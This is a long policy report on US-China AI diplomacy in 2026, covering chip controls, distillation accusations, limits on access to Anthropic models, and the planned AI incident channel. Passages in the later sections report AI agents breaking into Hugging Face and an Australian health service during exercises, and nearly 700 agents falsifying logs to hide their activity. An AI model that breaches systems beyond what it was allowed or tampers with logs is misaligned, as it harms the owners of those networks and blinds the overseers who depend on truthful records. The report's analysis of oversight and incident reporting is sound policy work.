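The Business Times reported that the truce rested partly on a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep exporting minerals. American officials showed restraint for a time. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a panel of US agencies had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. The administration left them off the list to avoid friction with Beijing.

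The chip rule of 16 November put this understanding in doubt. The next day, China's Commerce Ministry said the rule went against what the two presidents had agreed and that China would take countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, pointed out that Washington presents the rule as closing loopholes, not as a new restriction. Because the understanding is tacit, neither side can point to a text that would settle whether the rule breaches it.

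China's next moves were mild. The ministry renewed the suspension of the metals ban before it was due to expire on 27 November, although letting it expire would have been the easiest way to retaliate. A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines also agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. By early December, China had announced no countermeasure that it tied to the chip rule.

On 30 November, China's Commerce Ministry cited national security in announcing that, from 29 December, exporters of some advanced humanoid robots would need licences. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) described the step as a reply to July's American restrictions on foreign robots, so it probably had little to do with chips. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University saw it as part of a wider effort to control technologies in which Chinese companies play a key role. Chinese companies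 shipped 97% of the world's humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026.

Beijing had been quicker to retaliate earlier in the year. In June it put ten American companies on its export control list and restricted 46 from government procurement (Seth 2026, *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?*). On 5 August it tightened controls on drone exports to the United States and penalised several American organisations. China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) said it was responding to a series of restrictions by the US communications regulator and to Washington's addition of more than 40 Chinese entities to a forced-labour list. The ministry called its response "restrained" and threatened further measures.

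Chinese experts gave several reasons for China's restraint in November. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said US agencies had "different practices" and China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping the AI dispute from affecting the truce but could still escalate if the next chip measure went further. Xi also has to prepare for a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027 and would prefer calm relations until then. Trump's support for Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia may also have helped, though Beijing had probably planned the extension before that.

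These explanations could all be true, and under each of them the restraint is conditional. China renewed the suspension for only two months, and it does not yet know how strictly BIS will enforce the rule.

### The distillation dispute

Washington has also begun to treat the outputs of American models as something to protect. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, sent US agencies a memo accusing entities "principally based in China" of "industrial-scale" distillation. He wrote that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection and used jailbreaks to expose proprietary information (Alper and Khanna, 2026, *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models*). The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations baseless.

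The memo imposed no penalties, but Kratsios promised to share information with American companies, help them build defences and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies responsible. It would also create a public list of them and authorise the president to freeze their property. On 24 April the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message and told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

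Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) argues that the bill is more useful because its sanctions are optional. If Chinese developers stopped distillation and gave verifiable commitments, the president could decline to punish them. This would be a simpler bargain than one over chips, since Washington would only have to withhold sanctions. But the developers would first have to admit to the practice, and Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the gains in its Kimi K3 model.

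There is stronger public evidence that distillation happens than that Chinese models depend on it. Most of the evidence comes from the American companies that say they were targets. According to Lin, Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted distillation attempts by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot, and OpenAI linked part of a similar effort to people associated with Moonshot. Just Security, which favours sanctions, acknowledges that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one developer.

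China's fullest reply came on 27 July, after senior American officials had threatened investigations and sanctions. MOFCOM called the threats "AI hegemonism" and argued that Chinese companies release their models very soon after the American ones and already lead in some abilities. It also said that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. The short gap between releases is weak evidence that Chinese companies developed their models independently. According to Kyle Chan of Brookings, distillation mainly helps with post-training, the stage in which developers refine an existing model for particular tasks, and which they can repeat between major releases. The ministry's charge of double standards would be stronger if it had named the American companies.

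The dispute over distillation has also become part of the argument about chips. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a think-tank memo, urged the White House to address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. Chan explained to Lin that the two kinds of restriction would hurt at different times, because limits on distillation can delay the next update of an existing model, while limits on computing power delay the large training runs behind a new one.

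### Access to American models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying, although the government had not ordered a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) explains.

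The order treated British and Chinese customers alike, so it was not aimed only at China. The government cited national security but did not tell Anthropic its specific concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Any more precise account of the motive is therefore a guess.

The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5, which returned to the general public. Mythos 5, the more capable model, also returned, but in mid-July the government was still limiting it to approved American users, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026).

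The order had little direct effect on China because Anthropic had already left Chinese institutions out of the programme through which about 150 organisations in 15 countries used Mythos to find weaknesses in their software. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. But the order showed that Washington can restrict a finished model as well as the chips used to train it. It did so by instructing a company directly rather than through a standing rule. The AI Diffusion Rule had included a control on model weights (the trained parameters), but BIS removed the whole rule in November, as Holland & Knight noted.

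In principle, the United States could offer China access to a model like Mythos, because both countries run software with undiscovered flaws. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge called the idea "politically radioactive" in Washington. That is unlikely to change soon, because a model that can find flaws to repair them can also find them for an attacker.

### Chinese open-weight models

American officials could also try to restrict the use of Chinese open-weight models in the United States or press China to stop publishing them.

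Sanctions over distillation could restrict American use of Chinese models. If Washington froze a Chinese developer's property, American companies that had built products on its models might not know whether they could keep using them. The Chinese Commerce Ministry said in July that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged their government not to cut off access, because losing the models would make them less competitive. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, though it was promoting American ones. Any ban would also be hard to enforce against copies that companies had already downloaded.

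MacCarthy and Schonander warn against using the safety talks to press China to stop releasing open models. Nearly all Chinese models are open, and Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry. MacCarthy and Schonander would prefer the two countries to work together on making open models harder to misuse, which is an unsolved technical problem.

That advice is reasonable but would be hard to follow strictly. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the risk grows as the models improve. If the two governments were serious about keeping dangerous abilities away from criminals, they would eventually have to discuss whether certain models should be published at all. Limits on publishing would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, whose best models are already closed.

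### Should the safety talks cover chips?

Experts in both countries favour keeping chips out of the talks, but they want different things from the separation. MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to be a regular exchange between technical experts about how to test models and reduce risks. Neither side would be trading concessions, so there would be no reason to raise chips. They also say that China should not use the talks to loosen export controls, and that the United States should not use them to limit what Chinese models can do.

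Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wants tighter controls and the largest possible American lead. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying that even tougher controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". Keeping the controls out of the talks would protect them from being bargained away. But McGuire expects more from the talks than MacCarthy and Schonander do, including agreements that would constrain China's development of AI and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities.

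Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing said in May that handling chip exports separately from the AI talks "may help create a better atmosphere", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. He did not suggest that China should stop contesting the export controls.

Chinese officials claim more broadly that technology barriers contradict cooperation. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United States had interfered in scientific and technological cooperation between China and other countries with its November rule, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). In May 2025, after BIS warned companies about using Huawei's chips, the Commerce Ministry said Washington was depriving other countries of their right to develop AI, according to SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral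 bullying and protectionism'*.

In practice, Beijing has not made talks conditional on removing these barriers. The Commerce Ministry ended its angry statement of July 2026 by asking for more dialogue on AI. Three days after the chip rule came out, Xi received Trump in Shenzhen, and the Chinese readout included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. That would have been an obvious time to suspend the talks if China had wanted to make them depend on chips.

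This is some evidence that separation protects the talks, but it is only one case, and China had other reasons to stay calm that month. The separation is also weak, since the Treasury helped write the chip rule. Bessent and He Lifeng can put chips and AI safety on different agendas, but each will know what the other's government has just done.

If the AI talks are kept separate from the chip dispute, China's willingness to stay depends on what the United States asks for. China benefits from exchanging testing methods even if it gets no chips, because criminals with a capable model threaten Chinese banks and power grids as well as American ones. The meetings also let Beijing deal with Washington as an equal, and taking part requires little of China. These reasons are probably enough to keep Chinese officials coming.

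They are much less likely to persuade China to limit its own models. Under McGuire's approach, China would accept constraints on its development while the United States worked to widen its lead. Beijing could easily conclude that the safety agreement was another export control. Constraints on American development would make the bargain fairer, but if they were modest and China was already behind, China would still be giving up more.

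Including chips in the talks would give China a stronger reason to make concessions, but it would create two serious problems. Washington could not recall chips already sent to China, and it might have no good way to check whether China was keeping its promises. Any change in the chip rules could also disrupt the talks, and BIS has changed its controls every year since 2022. Tying chips to a specific agreement whose terms both sides can check makes more sense than tying them to the whole dialogue. For now, separate meetings seem the better choice, as long as nobody expects them to produce limits that require major sacrifices.

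Even then, some subjects will not stay separate. Triolo has proposed that the two governments agree on red lines that include model theft, which would bring part of the distillation dispute into the dialogue. The publication of open-weight models is even harder to separate, because it is both a safety question and the basis of China's commercial strategy.

### Pressure from Congress

Congress could prevent Trump from linking chip controls to talks with China by writing the limits into law. At present, the administration can loosen most of the controls through licences or new rules, as it did for the H200. Without that power, Trump would have less to offer Xi in any negotiation, including the trade talks.

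Both parties in Congress are pushing for tighter chip controls. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule as a sign that America was serious about closing loopholes, VOA reported. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused Commerce Secretary Lutnick of undermining national security by failing to act, according to Global Times. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects them to push the administration to enforce or reinstate strict controls on advanced AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. He thinks this is one reason both presidents want to strengthen their personal ties now.

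Congress is most likely to legislate on subjects it has already taken up: chip sales to China, remote access through foreign data centres, and distillation. Republican Representative Michael McCaul said on 29 November that he expected a chip bill to win support from both parties in the next Congress, according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026). Trump could veto it, and his support for Huang suggests that he might want to. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house, so many Republicans would have to vote against their own president. Democrats will find it easier to hold hearings and demand documents about licences and enforcement, because neither step needs the president's signature.

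The administration may tighten the controls despite Zhao's warning about escalation. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the same day that it would do so if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

The truce and the rare-earth suspension end on 10 January, within days of the new Congress taking office, and the suspension of the metals ban ends on 27 January. The deadline for licensing existing rentals of overseas chips is 17 February. Unless Trump and Xi agree on a longer extension when they meet in Miami in December, China will have to decide whether to keep allowing mineral exports before it knows how many of those rentals can continue.

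## The government talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The two governments have argued about chips since their first formal talks on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American diplomats, security officials and AI specialists met a delegation led by the North America department of the Chinese Foreign Ministry, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold the talks.

### Geneva, and why the talks lapsed

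The Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing the risks of AI, according to Geopolitechs. They complained about its misuse, including by China, which probably meant surveillance and disinformation. The Chinese delegates objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, including chip controls. They also wanted the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI. The Americans did not endorse that and preferred to speak of building a "global consensus" rather than of rules or standards.

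In separate readouts, Washington called the talks "candid and constructive", and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no project. Both said they wanted to keep talking, but they did not hold a second round for more than two years.

Poor preparation was part of the reason. Ryan Hass, a former US official who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). He said the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and what they could achieve. Hass helps run unofficial talks with Chinese experts, so he has some interest in stressing preparation, but the readouts support his account. American safety specialists had no authority to relax the chip controls, and Chinese diplomats who handle North America were not an obvious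 choice for discussing how to test a model.

Biden also had only eight months left in office after the Geneva talks, and he and Xi used their last meeting, in Lima that November, to make a statement on AI and nuclear weapons. The talks had produced nothing that a new president would have to honour or cancel. Geopolitechs found that the Trump administration showed little interest in restarting the safety talks and negotiated with China mainly about chip exports and computing power.

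### Mythos and the Beijing summit

In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model, which finds weaknesses in software, gave both governments a new reason to talk. Chinese institutions had no access to the model. Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC in May that Mythos was a "step function jump" and that he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google within months. He added that the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep such models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists.

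Some people in Beijing appeared to have similar worries. R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who takes part in the unofficial talks, told Hass that people there now admit their government cannot keep up with AI. American officials have complained of this for years, but Edelman thought it significant that the Chinese side was now saying it too.

Mythos was one reason for the talks, and the trade truce of October 2025 was another. The truce had made the presidents' meetings calmer and more frequent, so they had an occasion to raise AI. When Fox News asked Trump about guardrails after the Beijing summit of 14–15 May, he did not mention Mythos. He said that he and Xi had discussed guardrails and that he wanted some, but that they were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other". Alarm about the model seems to have influenced Bessent more than Trump.

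The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced on 19 May that the summit had produced an agreement to hold government talks. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said two major AI powers should work together to develop and govern the technology, but he did not say what the talks would cover. In September, Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, complained that China had still not set out a clear public agenda and was leaving Washington to shape much of it. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, was just as critical of the Americans for wanting to discuss shared risks while treating China's AI development as a strategic threat.

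Hass expected the May announcement to lead to something. He reasoned that the two presidents knew they would meet again in September and would not have raised expectations unless they intended to show progress by then.

### The unofficial talks behind the agenda

Brookings and Tsinghua have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. Edelman and Xiao described it together at a UN conference in Geneva in the summer of 2026. Edelman argued that in such talks private experts can look for places where the two countries' policies might overlap, and either government can disown the result. He said officials don't have time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies. The participants meet because both countries would suffer if AI set off a conflict that neither wanted, and Edelman did not claim that they trust each other's governments.

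Hass added that progress in the dialogue has been uneven, with sudden advances after meetings that seemed to achieve nothing. He thought cyberattacks on critical infrastructure were the most pressing subject for the official talks. Edelman mentioned bioterrorists' use of AI, which Chinese experts had also raised, but doubted Trump and Xi could discuss something so sensitive.

Xiao published the most detailed agenda from the Chinese side on 3 September, less than three weeks before the next official round. It sorts the risks into three groups, following the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by an international group of experts:

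- **Misuse by non-state actors.** The governments could name kinds of infrastructure that deserve special protection and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI. They could also cooperate against fraud and deepfakes.
- **Malfunctions of advanced systems.** A joint technical group could meet regularly to compare testing methods, reporting of incidents and rules for releasing models.
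- **Effects on society.** The governments could discuss protecting children, and what AI does to jobs and education.

Xiao considered misuse the most promising subject for early cooperation and the effects on society perhaps the least sensitive.

Xiao wrote that scientists have already discussed many of the technical issues in a growing number of Track 2 talks and in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. The main obstacles are political. Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet than they used to, and Xiao wanted them to be able to take part in talks without fearing that it would make later travel or academic exchanges harder. Meeting online and in third countries would help.

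The Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing on 25 August probably did less to prepare the agenda. It was the third meeting in a series that began in 2023, and the delegates also planned to discuss political trust, trade and other technologies, according to MLex. A single day of talks on so many subjects would have left little time for the details of AI testing.

It is hard to say how much officials borrowed from any of these experts. The subjects Bessent later named in September and November (AI agents that escape control, non-state actors, cyberattacks and testing before release) fit almost entirely into Xiao's first two groups. But officials could have drawn the same list from the news. Over the summer, agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Hugging Face's staff had used a Chinese open model to fight the attack. Either way, the overlap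 gave the two sides more of a common agenda than they had in Geneva.

### New York, 20 September 2026

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI on 20 September in New York, during the eighth round of their trade consultations. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line for AI incidents, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Bessent wanted to start on protocols that would give the two governments a shared view of the main risks, and expected senior officials to meet again in Shenzhen about two months later.

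Bessent also said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in and that AI companies could slow their research whenever they liked. That put him closer to advocates of restraint than one would expect from Trump's public remarks that week.

The Chinese account gave much less detail. The Commerce Ministry's spokesman listed tariff cuts, two new boards for trade and investment, and an extension of earlier trade arrangements. He then said in one sentence that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, Global Times reported. The summary in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges on trade "candid, in-depth and constructive".

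Neither side's account listed a technical agency among the participants. Specialists attended the Geneva talks but had little political backing. The New York negotiators had the presidents' confidence, but they had to discuss tariffs as well as AI.

China's highest priority that week was probably looser chip controls. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) described this as one of Xi's top requests for his visit.

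### The state visit to Washington

On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Xi's visit began the next day, the same day that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for shared international rules on AI. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that he and Xi would talk about AI but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He claimed that China took the same position, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Justice Department).

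A few hours later Xi stood next to him at the White House and said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Roytburg concluded that the administration's public posture did not fully match its private diplomacy. China could look like the responsible power without promising anything.

Trump's position and Bessent's are easier to reconcile than they sound, because agreeing to tell another government about an accident does not limit what a country's companies may build. Trump made roughly this distinction after the visit, when he had already accepted the dialogue and the channel. CBS News reported that he told reporters the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

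### The American and Chinese texts compared

The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit late on 25 September, Washington time. China published its version the next day. The table compares the American wording, as quoted by The Korea Times, with the English wording in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agreed to establish a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
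| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" |
| The next meeting | "The next exchange will occur by November 2026" | "with the next round to be held in November" |
| The incident channel | "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "agreed to establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

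In the American version the dialogue already exists, while in the Chinese one the two sides have agreed to create it. But both versions refer to a "next" meeting, so both sides seem to count the New York talks as the first. "Exchange" is a looser word than "round", so an American official could more easily apply it to a conversation on the sidelines of a summit, which became important in November.

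Neither text says who will take part, how often they will meet or which risks they will discuss. The stated purpose is only to exchange views. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the agreement also leaves open which incidents would justify using the channel.

The White House said that the two presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. The Chinese Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied the agreement. It said that China "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but kept using "artificial intelligence". Because the two governments issued separate statements, they could leave open whether China had adopted Trump's term.

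On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. He answered that the UN should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He described the talks with Washington partly as a contribution to stable US-China relations. Beijing seems to have seen the Geneva meeting in a similar way.

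### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the governments to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

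At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for both sides to manage their differences and for wider cooperation in trade, science and technology, and culture, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). The outlet reported no specific AI proposal from him, so Xiao's complaint about China's missing agenda still seemed to hold.

Trump and Xi met nine days later at a state guesthouse in Shenzhen. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump. The Straits Times noted that their departments had helped draft the chip rule of 16 November. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had attended the Beijing and Washington summits but had since resigned.

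China published its account first. It included promises of greater cooperation on AI and drug control, and of an action plan for what the two governments call a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Xinhua also reported that Xi had urged Trump to work with him to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

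The American account came from interviews and a press conference. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC about an understanding on human involvement in military decisions. The same day Trump said at the White House that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He said the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". He did not say what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply in each country, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

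This was still a change for Trump, who eight weeks earlier had presented the Justice Department as a sufficient guardrail. But he still wanted to win, and said at the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, thought Washington wanted to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

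Bessent's interview supports Cui's reading. He argued that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's published commitments to cooperation and human control are compatible with joint guardrails but do not oblige it to accept any specific guardrail.

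### Did the dialogue meet separately in November?

UDN reported in advance that the US and China had formally confirmed a session on AI for 27 November, and that their teams were working out the agenda and participants, partly online, under the trade mechanism. No other outlet seems to have given that date, and neither government appears to have announced afterwards that the session took place, so nobody outside the two governments can be sure that it did. There is no public list of participants and no known result.

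The governments do announce other meetings of this kind. The new Board of Trade's working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November. China's Commerce Ministry announced the meeting the next day and said it covered subjects including product regulation and market access, according to Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*. If the AI dialogue met three days later under the same trade negotiators, it is odd that the ministry did not mention it. But AI is more sensitive than farm products, and the two sides may have agreed to keep quiet.

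Another possibility is that the Shenzhen summit was itself the November exchange. Bessent had spoken since September of continuing the talks there, and The Korea Times took the American text to refer to the presidents' meeting. If so, the United States kept its promise, and Bessent attended. But he had also promised a comparison of testing methods, and the accounts of Shenzhen do not mention one. The presidents had one afternoon to cover everything from tariffs to drugs, so they were unlikely to discuss how to test a model.

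On 24 November, after the summit, the Chinese business outlet Caixin ran a commentary by Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should discuss next. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, proposed that the governments turn to what developers must do before they release a system. A caption still described the next round as due that month. This is only slight evidence that Shenzhen did not count as that round, because the caption may simply have repeated the September announcement. New York is the only publicly confirmed working session since Geneva.

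### December and the Miami summit

On 1 December, China's Commerce Ministry responded to an American warning to companies about Chinese regulations with a long list of complaints. It objected that the US Treasury had sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups and investors over alleged theft of trade secrets, which the ministry called baseless, UDN reported. The ministry also cited the new limits on renting chips abroad and said the American measures departed from what the two presidents had agreed.

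Bessent runs both the Treasury and the American side of the AI talks. The November chip rule went against Xiao's September advice not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of the dialogue. China has stayed in the talks anyway, and even the statement of 1 December ended with a call to build a stable relationship.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The meeting would be a good time to put the joint guardrails in writing, or at least to name the officials who will negotiate them. Trade will also take up the presidents' time, because the trade truce expires less than four weeks later. The economist Alicia García Herrero expects China's main aim before Miami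 to be stopping further American export controls.

### Are the talks empty?

In two and a half years, neither government has publicly accepted a limit on the AI that its companies may build, and the two have never issued a joint text from their AI talks. KJZZ's report on Trump's November trip described agreements to continue discussions rather than concrete changes. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that summits would not change Washington's choice to compete with China, and warned against "excessive illusions".

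Chris McGuire, who wants tighter chip controls, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He argued in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that cooperation is harder because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

McGuire still thinks the talks could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told CBS News that the emphasis on working-level contact in September was an attempt to make stability between the two countries more durable. People who take this view see regular meetings as worth having even if they never produce a treaty.

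Xiao gives the most concrete reason. An AI system in one country might malfunction and attack a network in the other, and the victim could easily mistake this for a deliberate attack. Officials might have very little time to decide, and they would probably judge better if they already knew their counterparts and knew something about how the other country tests and supervises its models. The meetings would show their benefit only in a crisis, so the lack of announcements beforehand is little evidence of their value either way.

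This is a good argument for regular contact, but the two governments have barely begun it. Their talks in Geneva and New York were 28 months apart, and it is uncertain whether they have held a working session since. Who attends also matters. Bessent and He can reach their presidents quickly, but neither would be the one investigating why an AI agent had broken into a hospital's computers. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that an incident channel would probably need dedicated technical staff. The joint technical group that Xiao proposed could supply them and would cost either government very little, but neither has announced such a group.

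The talks could also lapse for the same reason as before. They depend on Trump's friendship with Xi and on a Treasury secretary who has taken up the subject, and Trump has two years left in office. A technical group with its own meeting schedule would be easier for the next administration to inherit than a promise between presidents.

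## How a warning channel for AI incidents would work

In September 2026 the two governments each published one sentence saying they would establish a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compared it to a nuclear hotline, though neither sentence uses that term. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent added on 10 November that the channel would be direct, and that either government could use it to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models.

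No public text specifies who will staff the channel, what counts as an incident, how fast a warning must come, what it must contain or what the receiving government must do. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, raised much the same questions in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It also called for the governments to settle what happens when one of them fails to report. A Chinese participant in the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short, so the two governments planned to discuss the details in November.

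Neither government has announced that the channel is open. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* expected Trump and Xi to make progress toward opening it in Shenzhen, but the Chinese account of that summit includes only a general promise of cooperation on AI. The channel may exist without an announcement, since two officials with each other's phone numbers would satisfy the September wording. As of early December, there is no public sign that anyone has sent a warning or even a test message through it.

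### What should count as an incident

The channel might have to handle incidents like one in June 2026, when an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached anyone's individual records. Australia is a close American ally and was unlikely to take the break-in for an attack, but the incident leaves open whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing if the server had belonged to a Chinese health agency.

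Whether the channel would be used in this case depends on the threshold for an alert. Before the summit, American negotiators proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Experts have suggested other tests, which lead to different answers.

| Proposed by | What would trigger a warning | The June incident, with a Chinese server |
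|---|---|---|
| Paul Triolo, in VOA | An AI agent gets unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country | Yes |
| Kyle Chan, in VOA | Serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital | Probably not |
| American negotiators, in Stan | A national security threat | Unclear |
| Xiao | Several kinds of event, including unexpected behaviour by a frontier model | Yes |

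Triolo's test could produce many warnings, because agents now browse the web constantly and some will go where they should not. Chan's test would produce fewer, but a warning might come only after the hospital had shut.

Bessent's aim of preventing misunderstandings suggests a different test, which is whether the other government could mistake the event for an attack. An AI agent inside a Chinese power company's network would meet that test even before it damaged anything, but a costly failure confined to one American company would not. Technical staff could exchange periodic summaries of lesser incidents.

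It is harder to say how a warning channel would handle deliberate attacks. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that incidents could include attacks using AI as well as accidents in research. A government is unlikely to announce its own attack, but it might well want to warn about criminals using a model developed in its country.

### From the company to the other government

OpenAI would first have to notice what its model had done. Developers log their agents' actions, but agents may tamper with the logs. In the Hugging Face break-in, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, VOA reported. Developers therefore need records that their agents cannot alter. With an open-weight model, the developer may have no records. If a criminal in a third country downloaded a Chinese model and attacked an American bank with it, the Chinese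 developer might learn of the attack from the news.

The victim could also notice the incident first. Chinese engineers would see an intruder coming from American servers, with no way of knowing that it came from a test. Bessent described a channel for warning about one's own models, but in this case Beijing would need to ask whether the intruder was American, so the channel should also carry questions.

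Next, the company would have to tell its government. Triolo thinks both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing rules only partly do this. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the June incident probably would not have qualified. Some cases in which a model deceives its developer also count, so the rule might cover falsified logs. Even then, the report would normally go to the state government, which has no channel to the Chinese government.

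Since November 2025, China's cyberspace regulator has required network operators to report serious security incidents within hours, and within one hour for critical infrastructure. Those rules deal mainly with the operator of the damaged network, so they are less clearly useful if a Chinese company's AI agent breaks into a server in Ohio. Companies in both countries may also have reasons not to report an incident, and if neither government knows about it, neither can use the channel to warn the other.

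Somebody in Washington would then have to decide whether to warn Beijing. The Treasury leads the dialogue but does not investigate break-ins. The FBI, the federal cybersecurity agency and the National Security Council would all have an interest, and intelligence officials might object to telling China anything. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which the people who best understand frontier AI mostly work in companies and universities, while governments have the power to act in a crisis. If all these people had to agree on every warning, each one could take days to send.

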